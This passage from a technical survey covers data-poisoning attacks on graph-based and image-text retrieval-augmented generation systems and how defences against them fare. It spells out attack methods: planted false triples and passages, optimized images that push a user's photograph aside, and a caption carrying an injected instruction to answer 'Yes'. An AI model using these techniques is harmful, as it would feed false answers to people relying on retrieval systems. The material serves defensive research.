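|---|---|
| Unusual graph structure | 4.1% |
| Mismatched meaning | 3.3% |
| Structure and meaning combined | 5.5% |
| TransE trained on the clean graph | 19.8% |

After the TransE cleaning, 80.2% of the false triples remained, and the system still failed on 82.3% of the questions it had answered correctly with the clean graph.

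That survival rate is hard to interpret because Wang and colleagues do not report how many true triples the cleaning removed. A stricter cut-off would have removed more of the poison but also more true facts. TransE was also at a disadvantage because AURA had used a link prediction model to choose false values that such models score as plausible.

The amount of poison is also unusual. MetaQA's original graph has about 135,000 triples, and the false triples added to it outnumbered these by nearly two to one. A detector that looks for exceptions will struggle when most of the graph is false. An outside attacker would normally plant far fewer triples, which might be easier to recognise as exceptions or might be harder to find among the true ones.

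None of the four cleaning methods used schema rules. Wang and colleagues mention a film with both its true release year, 1997, and a false one, 2005. A rule allowing only one release year per film would flag that pair, though it would not show which year to delete. A search for entities with nearly identical relations might also find many of the invented entities, since AURA copies their relations from real ones.

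The researchers consider it impossible in practice for a thief to train TransE on the clean graph. An operator defending a graph against poisoning is in a better position because they may have an old backup. Comparing the current graph with the backup would reveal every triple added since, without statistical analysis, but the operator would still have to work out which additions were false.

### Schema checks during extraction

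GraphRAG systems can apply similar checks while a language model builds the graph. RAGU, an open-source system (Komarov, Bondarenko and colleagues, 2026), first extracts entities and checks them against a list of 29 types. It then extracts relations, using a list of 49 types, and requires both ends of each relation to match an entity that passed the first check.

This prevents relations between entities that the model never extracted, but it does not guarantee that the remaining relations make sense. In the paper's demonstration, the system is given text saying that Dennis Ritchie created the C programming language and records that he "works as" the C programming language. Both names and the relation are on the approved lists. A stricter rule requiring the object of "works as" to be a profession would reject the triple.

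*MemGraphRAG* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) learns its schema from the collection. The model extracts each fact along with a pattern such as (person, born in, country), and the system uses the fact only once its pattern has occurred often enough. A second component looks for existing facts that may contradict a new one. A third retrieves the source passages for both and decides whether to delete, merge or date the facts.

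The frequency test should remove odd facts, including some rare true ones, but an attacker can easily satisfy it. In a collection about cybersecurity, almost every page says that some malware uses some technique, so a false claim that Stuxnet uses phishing would fit a common pattern. Comparing passages is more promising, because it could bring the true and false claims together before anybody asks a question. But KEPo and GragPoison supply passages that describe the true fact as out of date, and a component that resolves contradictions by adding dates might accept that description.

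The main experiments on both systems measured ordinary answer quality, with errors that came from extraction and no attacker. In RAGU, turning validation on or off changed the correctness of answers by at most about 1.5 percentage points. In MemGraphRAG, removing the schema filter lowered accuracy on medical questions from 68.4% to 65.9%, and removing conflict resolution lowered accuracy on HotpotQA from 69.4% to 67.0%. These gains are useful but provide little evidence about resistance to poisoning.

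Other checks compare each triple with the passage it came from. *GraphMERT* (2025) uses a language model to judge whether the source text supports the triple and whether the relation is used properly. *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) applies a similar standard and counts only 2.4% of 6,014 extracted triples as faulty. But if a planted page falsely states that Stuxnet uses phishing, a triple that repeats the claim counts as correct because it matches its source. Better extraction could help an attacker, because more planted claims would reach the graph.

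The system in *A Tale of Two Graphs* also corrects or deletes a relation when newly retrieved evidence contradicts it. This repairs mistakes, but a planted page could cause the system to alter or delete a true relation.

### What consistency can establish

A graph's structure makes some falsehoods easier to find. The graph stores rival values under the same entity and relation, so software can find two birthplaces for Curie with a simple lookup. In a text collection, it would first have to recognise that two differently worded passages are about the same fact. This advantage disappears if the true value is missing or the relation allows several values, and an attacker can look for such cases.

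A consistency check can reveal that a set of triples cannot all be true, but not which one is false or whether a consistent set is true. For example, a graph of the events in a novel could satisfy every rule in this section. To find out whether Curie studied in Vienna, someone would need to check a biography or the university's records and know that neither had copied the claim from the graph.

Strict rules also reject true facts. Lviv has belonged to Austria-Hungary, Poland, the Soviet Union and Ukraine, so a graph that allows each city one country can record only part of its history. Historians may disagree about where somebody was born, and an editor may want to record both places. Wikidata warns editors about rule violations instead of blocking the edits, so it keeps such facts, along with some false ones.

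An operator with full control of the graph can block some rule violations and only flag others. Blocking a birthplace that isn't a place would exclude few true facts, while a second birthplace deserves a warning and a check of the sources. Someone then has to review the warnings, which would not include the false claim about Vienna.

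## Defences at retrieval and answer time in graph systems

Some false facts, such as the claim that Marie Curie studied in Vienna, will pass every check on the graph itself. The operator can still try to keep them out of answers by rewording questions, filtering what the system retrieves or checking what the model writes.

### Rewording questions and filtering suspicious text

Rewording the target question might make PoisonedRAG's passages harder to retrieve, because they contain a copy of it, but GragPoison doesn't depend on the wording. Liang and colleagues had GPT-4o write five versions of each question and averaged the results. GragPoison's success rate fell by 2.9 percentage points on medical questions and 1.5 on MuSiQue, and did not fall on geography or cybersecurity. Any version of a question about Stuxnet still has to name Stuxnet, so local search finds much the same entities, including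 the planted ones.

They also removed a restriction from GraphRAG's prompt so that the model could use its own knowledge alongside the retrieved material. This lowered the attack's success rate by 5.8 points on medical questions and by 0.9 to 2.2 points on the others. GragPoison dates its invented changes after the model's training ended, so the model has no knowledge from that period that could contradict them. The test was also mild because the new prompt allowed the model to use its knowledge but did not instruct it to check anything.

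A perplexity filter flags text to which a language model assigns unusually low probability. For planted passages written by GPT-4o, the filter's AUC was 0.53. AUC is the chance that the filter ranks a random planted passage as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For passages written by Llama, the AUC was 0.68, but catching 80% of them meant flagging 60% of the clean text. In a collection of 10,000 passages with 100 planted ones, that filter would remove 80 planted passages and 5,940 clean ones.

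Chen and colleagues had similar results with KEPo. The table shows its success rates on GraphRAG.

| Defence | Stories | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6% | 43.3% |
| Rewording the question | 41.3% | 43.2% |
| Telling the model to ignore retrieved instructions | 41.5% | 43.1% |
| Filtering out suspicious commands and off-topic phrases | 41.0% | 42.9% |

The last two defences target prompt injection, but KEPo's text contains no commands. At least 98.6% of the poisoned text survived each defence. The rates without a defence match KEPo's results in global search, so the experiment provides little evidence about local search, where KEPo is much stronger and a defence is needed most.

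Neither team tested an attacker who knew about these defences, but the ordinary attacks already got past them.

### Checking the reasoning

If a prompt contains both a true and a false account, the model might reason differently each time it answers. Liang and colleagues generated three answers to each question from the same retrieved material, with a little randomness, and had a language model compare the reasoning. This detected about 10% of the attacks on geography and medicine but was ineffective on cybersecurity. A convincing false account produces the same wrong answer each time, so consistency is poor evidence of truth. The method also triples the computation needed to answer. Again, they did not test an attacker trying to evade the method.

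Alizadeh Noughabi, Zarrinkalam and Dehghantanha presented HoG-GRAG at the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. According to He's thesis on building regulations, it splits a multi-hop question into ordered sub-questions, checks each hop separately for signs of poisoning, and removes the entities and relations that seem compromised.

For the Stuxnet question, the first sub-question would be which technique the malware uses. The graph would return both DLL injection and the planted answer, phishing, a conflict that might not be visible in the final answer. Removing the phishing relation at this step would also stop the search from following genuine facts about phishing to the wrong countermeasure.

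Deciding which relation to remove is harder. GragPoison's claim of recency could mislead the check into discarding the true relation, just as it could mislead MemGraphRAG's handling of contradictions. The thesis points out that such defences weigh sources against one another and do not compare the graph's values with an outside authority.

### Trust ratings

Liang and colleagues got their best result by adding a sentence to every passage stating how trustworthy its source was, with 3 out of 5 for questionable sources and 5 out of 5 for clean ones. This lowered GragPoison's success rate on MuSiQue from 89.2% to 45.7%.

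However, the researchers assigned the ratings themselves, knowing which passages they had planted. A real operator would not know which passages were poisoned, and would give some genuine pages a low rating and some poisoned ones a high rating. For example, a false edit to a respected Wikipedia article would receive the article's high rating. The experiment therefore shows how much accurate ratings could help, and even with them the attack succeeded on almost half of the questions.

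The researchers did not test an attacker who knew about the ratings. Because each rating was an ordinary sentence in the passage, such an attacker could add "5/5" to the planted text. A safer system would store ratings separately, where passage authors could not write them.

*TriShieldRAG* (2026), a layered defence for RAG in general, relies on labels in a similar way:

trust = 0.45 × source rating + 0.35 × agreement with other documents + 0.20 × relevance

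In its experiments, curated sources have a rating of 1, unknown sources 0.5 and sources already tagged as poisoned 0.1. Any document from a curated source scores at least 0.45, which is above the cut-off, so this step can never remove it. This protects genuine documents but would also protect a false edit to a curated page.

*Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a way to estimate ratings that are not known in advance. The system links documents that share a source, support each other or contradict each other. People give feedback, and the system spreads the resulting trust scores along the links. The system needs the feedback because the links show only whether documents agree, not whether they are reliable. An attacker might still exploit the links, since GragPoison's supporting texts back each other up and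 KEPo's text agrees with the genuine source about the past.

### Keeping sources attached to merged facts

A graph system also has to preserve ratings when it merges facts. According to Microsoft's documentation, GraphRAG keeps a list of the chunks that mention each entity, but the list does not show which chunk supports which claim in the entity's merged description.

Suppose 30 chunks mention Stuxnet, with 29 rated 5 and one planted chunk rated 3. If the system averages the ratings, the whole description, including the false claim, gets 4.9. If it uses the lowest rating, the whole description gets 3, and an attacker could discredit everything the collection contains about Stuxnet by planting a single page.

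Real provenance tracking would have to record the source of each claim separately and keep that record when the system merges descriptions, writes community summaries and composes answers. *GraphRAGProv* (El Amrani and Galárraga, 2026) shows how part of this could work. Its system gives every extracted triple its own identifier and links it to the exact words in the source. If two pages state the same fact, the system keeps two records. A language model translates the question into a database query, and the database returns the answer with a formula showing which records produced it.

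In the formula, multiplication means that the answer needed both records, and addition means that either would have been enough. Suppose records *a* and *b*, from different pages, both state that Stuxnet uses DLL injection, and record *c* gives the countermeasure. The formula for the answer is

(a + b) × c

The answer still stands if the operator stops trusting the page behind *a*, because *b* and *c* support it, but not if the operator stops trusting the page behind *c*. An operator could also rate the answer by taking the highest rating among alternatives and the lowest among records that the answer needs. If *a*, *b* and *c* were rated 3, 5 and 5, the answer would get 5. A rival answer that needed a planted record rated 3 would get 3.

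El Amrani and Galárraga obtained complete traces for 193 of 200 questions from 2WikiMultihopQA and 118 of 200 from MuSiQue. The conditions were favourable because the model that built the graphs and queries could see each question, its expected answer and the supporting evidence. The system also avoids the hardest part of the problem because it does not use merged descriptions or community summaries. It takes its answer directly from the database and gives none if the query finds nothing.

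A complete trace does not guarantee that an answer is true. Asked which country a film's director came from, the system correctly answered India, but the word it cited described the film, not the director. The researchers did not test poisoning, but an answer based on a planted page would have a complete trace to a false sentence. The trace would help mainly after someone had identified the page as false, by showing which answers depended on it.

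### A three-layer defence for building regulations

He's thesis tested three defences separately and together in LightRAG:

- The source filter favours passages from documents on an approved list and checks that the files are unchanged.
- The value check compares numerical relations in the graph with a table of 145 official values and removes those that conflict.
- The citation check uses a small language model to test each sentence of the answer against the sources it cites, and withholds the answer unless they support it.

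The adapted GragPoison attack described earlier targeted 72 questions, and another 78 served as a control. The thesis ran every question three times.

| Defence | Attack success | Attacked questions refused | Attacked questions correct | Other questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 0% | 42.1% | 89.7% |
| Source filter | 2.3% | 0% | 85.6% | 92.3% |
| Value check | 16.7% | 0% | 44.9% | 87.2% |
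| Citation check | 4.6% | 72.2% | 4.6% | 15.4% |

All three together reduced the attack's success rate to zero, but the system refused 80% of the attacked questions and answered only 17% correctly. That is much worse than having no defence, unless a wrong answer is far more harmful than no answer. The attack success rate alone does not show this, because a refusal counts as a failed attack.

The citation check caused most of the refusals. In the main experiment, it never found that a source contradicted an answer, only that the source did not confirm it. LightRAG cites whole files, so the check had to compare each sentence with many unrelated passages. More precise citations might make the check more useful, although a planted passage would still support the false answer drawn from it.

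The value check, by contrast, failed because the planted text mostly contained false claims about when a rule applies, which cannot be checked against a table of numbers. The table also covered only about half of the questions, and the check left the planted passages in the prompt.

The source filter worked well without judging any content. Its list of sources did not depend on knowing which documents were poisoned, as the trust ratings on MuSiQue did, because anyone can list the official building regulations. But the filter was sensitive to its settings. It also penalises passages that only one search method ranks highly, and switching the graph search used in that comparison lowered accuracy on a clean collection by 32 points.

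The filter removes an unapproved document's passages, but not the entity and relation descriptions that LightRAG has already extracted from it. Every attack that got past the filter succeeded without a citation to any planted passage. For two of the questions, the researcher inspected the full prompt and found the false claim in the descriptions every time.

A genuine document missing from the approved list can get through in the same way. When the real 2026 amendment was left off the list, the system still correctly answered 17 of the 20 questions that depended on it, one more than when the amendment was on the list. The thesis therefore recommends checking documents before indexing them. An operator with a reliable list of approved documents has little reason to let others into the graph.

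The thesis tested an attacker who knew the defence and designed a separate version of the attack to evade each layer. Against the full defence, no version succeeded more often than the ordinary attack, but the source filter had removed every planted passage, which left little to compare. Against the citation check alone, the version designed to evade it had no clear advantage either. The attackers did not revise their text in response to the checker's verdicts. They also did not deliberately exploit the unfiltered descriptions, which seem the most promising route for an attacker.

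### Training the model to expect a corrupted graph

*DMI-RAG*, a poster by Fei, Fei and colleagues at the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, changes the answering model instead of filtering its input. It trains the model to prefer answers based on a clean graph over answers based on a corrupted one. It also trains the model to represent a clean piece of graph similarly to a harmlessly altered copy and differently from a corrupted one. A second model generates increasingly confusing corruptions as the first improves.

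They tested the method on HotpotQA questions with a graph from Wikidata, after corrupting 30% of its edges with equal shares of insertions, deletions and changed relations. The score is the share of answers that exactly match the correct one.

| Method | Clean graph | Corrupted graph | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 38.2% | 19.5% | 49.0% |
| ATM, the best earlier method | 43.1% | 30.2% | 29.9% |
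| DMI-RAG | 46.2% | 39.8% | 13.9% |

DMI-RAG scored higher on both graphs, so its smaller drop was not due to a low starting score. Its advantage also held at a lower corruption level, with 10% of edges corrupted, where it lost 4.2% of its score and ATM lost 12.3%.

It is less clear how well this would work against a targeted attack, which could make far fewer changes and still corrupt every fact needed to answer one question. Training may help a model discount an odd relation, but it cannot restore a deleted fact that the model has not learned.

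The training also requires a lot of computation, with three or four rounds of about 13 hours each on 16 A100 processors. The finished system takes 38% longer to answer. An operator who relies on a model available only through a company's API may be unable to use the method.

Fei and colleagues describe three attackers with full knowledge of the defence and report that it withstood them all. They give a detection rate of 100% for one of these attackers, but do not explain what counts as detection in a system trained to answer questions. They report no answer accuracy under any of the three attacks, so readers cannot tell how much of the 13.9% result would hold against an attacker who had prepared for the defence.

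## Poisoned image-text pairs

An image-text collection pairs each picture with some text, such as a caption, a product description or a paragraph from an encyclopedia. These pairings are its only structure, with no relations to follow or schema to enforce. An attacker therefore has to supply a picture and text that fit together, and a defender can also check whether they do.

### Searching pictures and text in one space

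Most of the systems in these experiments use CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, or a close relative. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder that place their embeddings in the same space, so software can measure the cosine similarity between a photograph and a sentence. Yang, He and colleagues (2022) explain in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders* that, for each batch of N captioned images, training raises the similarity of the N true pairs and lowers that of the N² − N wrong combinations. A batch of 128 has 16,256 wrong combinations.

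One attack corrupted the training of the encoders. It added 125 pairs that matched sentences about sheep with one picture of an aeroplane, which made up 0.08% of the training data. Afterwards, that picture was among the top ten results for 97% of new sentences about sheep, compared with 3% for a baseline of randomly chosen sentences. The attacks in the rest of this section do not change the encoders and instead plant pairs in the collection that the system searches.

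What an attacker has to forge depends on what the system compares with the question. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Vis-Poison*, describe two common designs for questions that contain only text. One compares the question directly with each stored image. The other compares it with a caption, which a model has often written automatically. A third design uses both:

score = α × similarity(question, image) + (1 − α) × similarity(question, caption)

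Here α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the image counts.

If a question includes a photograph, the system can combine the embeddings of the photograph and the question's text into one, do the same for every stored pair, and compare the results. If it combines embeddings by adding them, the score before rescaling is the sum of four similarities: image with image, text with text, the question's image with the stored text, and the question's text with the stored image. A planted pair that contains the user's own photograph gets the highest possible image-with-image similarity. The system then passes the retrieved pairs to a vision-language model, which is a language model that also accepts images.

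### A false description under the user's own photograph

Liu and colleagues, whose Poisoned-MRAG attack later appeared under the name MRAG-Corrupter, write the two conditions as formulas. Let Q be a question with its image, P a planted pair, and A the attacker's answer:

similarity(f(Q), f(P)) > similarity(f(Q), f(D)) for every genuine pair D

model(Q, P) = A

The function f gives the fused embedding. The first formula is stricter than necessary, since the system retrieves several pairs.

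One of their examples is a photograph of a Boeing 707 with the question of who developed the aircraft. The attacker builds the text in three steps, adapted from PoisonedRAG:

1. A language model looks at the photograph and invents something that could answer the question, here a Paris company called Aerovision Industries, along with a description of about 100 words.
2. GPT-4o tests the description and rewrites it if it doesn't produce that answer.
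3. The attacker paraphrases the description to get five versions and puts the question in front of each.

Liu and colleagues put the entire false claim in the text because existing ways of steering an unseen model through an image were too slow or too weak.

The picture's job is to get the pair retrieved, and the attacker can choose it in two ways. In the "dirty-label" version, the attacker attaches the user's own photograph to the false text. This requires no access to the retriever, the collection or the model. In the "clean-label" version, an image generator draws a picture from the false description, so that picture and text both show the imaginary company's aircraft. This could help on a site where moderators compare the two. The generated picture usually differs too much from the user's photograph to be retrieved, so the attacker makes a small change δ to its pixels that minimizes

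loss(δ) = 1 − cos(f(Q), f(B + δ, T)), with no pixel value changing by more than ε

where B is the generated picture and T the planted text. The attacker needs the retriever's parameters for this calculation, which takes less than a minute per image on one graphics processor. The default ε is 32/255, or about an eighth of the full brightness range. Liu and colleagues consider the change hard for reviewers to see, but they don't report a test with people. With a limit of 8/255, the attack's success rate on one test set fell from 94% to 74%.

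### How much the picture and the text each contribute

Liu and colleagues ran the attack on 50 questions from each of two collections, InfoSeek (481,782 image-text pairs) and OVEN (335,135). They planted five pairs per question, and the system retrieved three pairs per question. They counted an attack as successful if GPT-4o judged that the reply matched the attacker's answer. Across eight vision-language models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2, the dirty-label version succeeded on an average of 98% of InfoSeek questions and 94% of OVEN questions, and the clean-label version on 90% and 86%.

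Their tests of the separate components, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on InfoSeek, show what each part adds.

| Planted image | Planted text | Share of planted pairs retrieved | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's photograph | Question and false description | 100% | 98% |
| User's photograph | False description only | 75% | 76% |
| Optimized image | Question and false description | 97% | 94% |
| Optimized image | False description only | 42% | 32% |
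| Generated image, not optimized | Question and false description | 31% | 28% |
| Generated image, not optimized | False description only | 1% | 2% |

The choice of image affects retrieval most, with the rate rising from 31% to 100% when the user's photograph replaces the generated one. The copied question also matters, especially with an optimized image. In every row, the attack's success rate is close to the retrieval rate, so the model's answer nearly always followed the description once it was retrieved.

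PoisonedRAG, adapted by adding a generated picture, did much worse. The system retrieved 5% of the planted pairs, and none of the attacks succeeded. These pairs resemble those in the fifth row, except that the attacker made them from the question's wording without seeing the photograph. The attacker therefore seems to need the photograph to succeed.

That is a demanding requirement, since both versions of the attack depend on the exact image, either by copying it or by optimizing towards it. An attacker can obtain a manufacturer's product picture or a widely shared press photograph, and many users may submit the same file, but an attacker can't obtain in advance a picture that a tourist has just taken of the White House. Liu and colleagues do not report a test in which the user submits a different photograph of the same object. Such a test would show how far the 98% figure applies outside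 the laboratory.

In the default set-up, as in the original PoisonedRAG experiments, planted pairs can fill the whole context. When the system retrieved more pairs than the five planted ones, the clean-label success rate dropped to around 30%, while the dirty-label rate stayed above 80%. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model could distinguish the generated pictures from the genuine ones, which looked more like the photograph in the question.

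### One planted pair for one question

An attacker doesn't need the user's photograph if the question is only text. *MM-POISONRAG* (Ha, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) studies such questions with systems that compare the question with the stored images but not with their captions. In one example, the question is what the tennis player Virginia Ruzici is wearing around her neck, and the correct answer is a medal. In the paper's local attack, the attacker plants one false image-caption pair per question. For this example, GPT-4 chose a scarf as the wrong answer and wrote a matching caption, and an image generator then drew Ruzici wearing a scarf.

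A stronger version uses the retriever's parameters to adjust the generated image I so that it moves closer to the question Q in the shared space:

maximize cos(image embedding of I, text embedding of Q), keeping I close to the generated picture

Ha and colleagues used 125 questions from MultimodalQA (MMQA) and 1,261 from WebQA. They kept only questions that two vision-language models, LLaVA and Qwen-VL-Chat, both got wrong without retrieval. This makes the test hard for the defender, since the models cannot answer these questions correctly from their training alone.

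With CLIP as the retriever and LLaVA writing the answers, the basic version of the attack led the system to give the attacker's answer to 22% of MMQA questions, and the optimized version raised this to 57%. On WebQA the rates were 19% and 23%, although the system retrieved the optimized pair almost every time. Systems receive two pairs for each WebQA question, so a genuine pair can accompany the planted one.

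Many systems add a reranker, a model that reorders the retrieved items before the answering model sees them. The reranker tested here scored each image-text pair by how likely the reranker was to answer "Yes" when asked whether the image was relevant. Such a reranker gives high scores to pictures drawn to fit the question. On MMQA, it strengthened the basic attack, which rose from 22% to 40%, but slightly weakened the optimized one, which fell from 57% to 49%.

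The researchers also conclude that the optimized images work well against retrievers the attacker has no access to, but the evidence is mixed. Optimization raised the retrieval rate on MMQA from 36% to 89% against CLIP. The same images reached 53% against OpenCLIP, a related model trained separately, compared with 45% for unoptimized images. Most of the success on OpenCLIP therefore came from the generated picture rather than the pixel changes.

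### One image for every question

The global attack exploits a peculiarity of CLIP. Although images and text share a space, their embeddings form separate clusters, and even a relevant picture is some distance from the question. An artificial image that moves into the text cluster can be closer to every question than any genuine photograph is. Ha and colleagues start from random noise and adjust the image to maximize

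sum over all questions Q of cos(image embedding, text embedding of Q)

The image can be meaningless. Its caption contains a claim that the pair is always relevant and an instruction for the model to answer "Yes", so this part of the attack is prompt injection.

With five such pairs for the entire test set and no reranker, the system retrieved the genuine image for 2% of MMQA questions, down from 83%, and for 0% of WebQA questions, down from 60%. LLaVA's accuracy fell from 59% to 9% on MMQA and from 26% to 13% on WebQA.

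In another version, the attacker knows every model in the system and plants a single pair. The image is also optimized to make the reranker output "Yes" and the answering model output "sorry". The headline result of 0% accuracy comes from this version, with Qwen-VL-Chat on WebQA. With LLaVA on MMQA, accuracy was between 10% and 23%. When the reranker and the answering model were different, accuracy on MMQA barely changed, falling from 50% to 47% in one set-up. The global attack also transferred poorly to other retrievers. The attack is a serious threat mainly to operators who use public models without modification.

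### When the text carries the false claim

Ha and colleagues tested whether an attacker could succeed by changing only the text. They paired each false caption with different images and ran the MMQA questions with CLIP, LLaVA and no reranker.

| Image paired with the false caption | Planted pair retrieved | Attacker's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated and optimized | 88.8% | 56.8% | 11.2% |
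| Generated | 36.0% | 22.4% | 41.6% |
| Genuine | 43.2% | 4.8% | 60.0% |
| Blank | 0% | 4.8% | 60.0% |
| Unrelated photograph | 0% | 5.6% | 58.4% |

Without an attack, the system answered 59.2% of questions correctly. The system gives the attacker's answer about 5% of the time even when it never retrieves the planted pair, so 5% is roughly the minimum success rate for a targeted attack here.

The blank image fails because the retriever doesn't use captions, but some retrievers do. *Hidden in the Metadata* (Edemacu and Shokri, 2026) used the weighted score that includes the caption. False captions on unchanged images reached the top results for more than 35% of MMQA questions with every retriever tested, and for up to 90% of WebQA questions.

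More surprisingly, when the image was genuine, the system often retrieved the false caption but gave the attacker's answer no more often than with a blank image. The reported retrieval rate may be somewhat too high. The system returns only one pair, but the rates for the planted pair and the genuine pair with the same image add up to 91%, and before the attack the system found that image for only 83% of questions. Even so, the caption seems to have had almost no influence on the answers.

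The likely reason is that the answer was visible. If a photograph shows Ruzici with a medal, LLaVA can disregard a caption that mentions a scarf. But a photograph of a Boeing 707 can't disprove the claim that Aerovision Industries developed it. Poisoned-MRAG puts the false claim in the text because most of its questions ask for background knowledge. To change the answer to a question about appearance, an attacker also has to change the picture.

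Eletter, Aijaz and Nakov (2026), in *Trust Before Fusion*, found the same imbalance on 110 questions that need factual answers several sentences long. They gave the models true or false text passages and one image, which was either genuine or corrupted in one of seven ways, such as giving it a false caption or replacing it with an image from another question. False passages lowered the support score, a language model's rating of how strongly trusted evidence backs the answer, by 9 to 42 points out of 100, depending on the system. With true passages, corrupted images changed the score by at most 2.6 points on average. The test favours text because the model received several passages but only one image, and the researchers acknowledge that the questions rarely require a picture.

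### What makes a pair false

A pair can mislead even if neither the image nor the caption is false by itself. An automatic consistency check measures the similarity between the image and caption embeddings and removes pairs that score below a threshold. This check should catch some kinds of falsehood better than others.

| Kind of pair | Example | Would the check catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| True image, visibly false caption | Ruzici with a medal, captioned as wearing a scarf | Perhaps, if the encoder registers that detail |
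| True image, false background claim | A Boeing 707 credited to Aerovision Industries | Probably not, since the text still describes an airliner |
| Mismatched pair | A sentence about sheep with an aeroplane | Yes, unless the two subjects look alike |
| Altered or generated image, matching caption | An invented picture of Ruzici in a scarf | No |

Only the last row has a direct test. Ha and colleagues used more than 50,000 genuine pairs to set a threshold at which the check would wrongly reject 5% of them. The check caught none of the poisoned pairs from any version of their attack. Rejecting pairs at random would have caught about 5%, so the poisoned pairs must have matched better than many genuine ones. This is unsurprising for the local attack, because the image generator drew each picture from its caption. The global attack moves the image towards text in general, so the image resembles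 almost any caption, even an unrelated one.

The dirty-label pairs of Liu and colleagues belong in the second row. Liu and colleagues expect strict moderators to notice that the photograph and text don't match, but they didn't run an automatic consistency check. A person who recognizes a Boeing 707 would object to the text. CLIP might also recognize the aircraft, but its similarity score covers the whole description, most of which fits any large jet.

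An attacker who keeps the true image can also prepare for a check that the caption matches it. Edemacu and Shokri generate many false captions, discard those whose similarity to the image is below a chosen threshold, and plant the remaining one that best matches the question. They found that consistency checks did little against captions selected this way. A system that writes its own captions guarantees that they match the images, but it is no better protected, because an attacker who controls only the image can still push irrelevant pictures up the ranking, as *FAIRP* (2026) shows.

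A vision-language model could compare the picture and the caption in more detail than a single similarity score allows, which should help with a visible contradiction such as the medal and the scarf. It wouldn't help when the picture and caption agree on something false. A checker couldn't reject the invented picture of Ruzici without information about what she actually wore.

### Other defences

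Liu and colleagues tested several other defences against Poisoned-MRAG. The table shows attack success with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and, where they measured it, accuracy with the defence in place but no attack.

| Defence | Dirty-label success | Clean-label success | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 94% | 96% |
| Rewording the question | 95% | 74% | – |
| Removing duplicate images | 54% | 94% | – |
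| Searching with the question's image only | 85% | 60% | 35% |
| Searching with the question's text only | 40% | 75% | 15% |
| Searching with each and merging the results | 85% | 65% | 60% |
| Cleaning every image (OVEN) | 92% | 22% | 70% |

All the figures except those in the last row are for InfoSeek, and those for the three changes to the search come from only 20 questions. On OVEN, the rates before cleaning were 96% and 88%, and accuracy was 82%.

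Removing duplicates works against the dirty-label version because all five planted pairs contain the same photograph, so only one survives. But the filter compares exact file fingerprints, so an attacker could evade it by changing a single pixel in each copy. Changing the search does more harm than good because the system can no longer find the right material for ordinary questions. Cleaning passes each image through a model that removes small pixel changes and restores the content. It is the best defence against optimized images, but it does little when the attacker uses an unmodified photograph. Cleaning the OVEN collection took about 23 hours on four A100 processors.

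Ha and colleagues had no more success with standard detectors. When the threshold was high enough to flag no clean items, neither a perplexity test nor a search for suspicious pixel changes flagged any poisoned ones. With a lower threshold, the perplexity test flagged 33% of clean items and 33% of those from the basic local attack. A detector that combined the two signals caught 10% of items from the basic attack and 3–7% of those from the other attacks, while flagging 5% of clean items.

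Checking the text against outside facts seems more promising. Liang, Chen and colleagues combined a detector for malicious instructions with a fact-checker that searches the web, and tested both on poisoned text for 180 questions. Together they blocked all the text from PoisonedEye, an image-text attack that relies on planted instructions, and much of the text from the MM-PoisonRAG attack. This check does not examine the picture. It might also flag Aerovision Industries if the checker treats a company with no trace on the web as suspicious. A false claim about a private product catalogue would be harder to verify.

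Another option is to have the system choose which source to use for each question. Eletter and colleagues have the model write one answer from memory, one from the retrieved text, and one from the text and image together. A language model then assesses the evidence and selects an answer. This raised GPT-4o-mini's support score from 49 to 75 out of 100 when the text was false, but lowered it from 91 to 88 when the text was true.

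The gain came almost entirely from ignoring the retrieved material. When the text was false, the system chose the answer from memory 99% of the time, and always answering from memory would have scored 77. This works for well-known subjects but helps little with questions like those of Ha and colleagues, which the models could not answer without retrieval. A simpler version that assessed only the text did about as well, averaging 80 across true and false text, compared with 82 for the full version. The method also depends on the model's judgment, and with Llama 3.2 11B it lowered the score on false text from 38 to 26.

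### Evidence from newer models

The main success rates come from older models. Liu and colleagues mostly used leading models from 2024, and Ha and colleagues used smaller, weaker open models. None of the 2026 studies cited here repeats either attack from retrieval to final answer on current models. Eletter and colleagues used their own false material and mostly small or older models, while Liang, Chen and colleagues tested only whether a filter would block the earlier attacks' text.

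The closest evidence comes from the Vis-Poison experiments, in which edited images without any planted text misled GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and four other models on 40–65% of questions. Newer models are therefore unlikely to have learned to discount retrieved images. The result is weaker evidence about planted descriptions, such as the one of Aerovision Industries, because a newer model may recognize the Boeing 707 and rely more on what it learned in training.

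## Poison in images alone, page scans and metadata

In most of the image-text attacks above, the planted text contained the false claim. An operator can remove that text by replacing the uploader's caption with one written by a model. When Ju, Chen and colleagues tried earlier image-text attacks on a system that does this in *FAIRP*, the average success rate was only 2.3%. The attacker then has to use the image itself, either to push genuine evidence out of the results or to show something false.

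### Pushing genuine evidence out of the results

In the FAIRP attack, the attacker changes the pixels of pictures unrelated to the question, such as one of a cyclist doing a trick, until the retriever ranks them above the genuine records. The system's captioning model still describes the cyclist correctly, so the record contains no false claim, but it takes the place of evidence needed to answer the question. In one example, the correct answer was *Vitis labrusca*, a grape species, and the attacked system answered "Unknown".

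The questions combine a photograph with text. To alter a picture, the attacker minimizes

loss = retrieval term + 0.1 × caption term + 0.1 × appearance term

The retrieval term is max(0, b + 0.3 − s), where s is the similarity between the altered picture and the question, and b is the score of the best genuine record. If b is 0.5, the attacker keeps raising s until it reaches 0.8. The margin of 0.3 compensates for the caption, which the attacker doesn't control and which usually lowers the record's score. The caption term rises as the captioning model becomes less likely to repeat its description of the original picture, and the appearance term penalizes visible changes.

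The caption term matters most when one model does both the retrieval and the captioning. With BLIP in both roles, adding the term raised the share of altered pictures that kept exactly the same caption from 2% to 73%. In the main experiments, which used separate models, it raised the share from 68% to 90%.

The attacker needs the user's question, including the photograph, and the parameters of both the retriever's image encoder and the captioning model. When the researchers tried the altered pictures on a different retriever, a planted record reached the top three for only 3% of questions.

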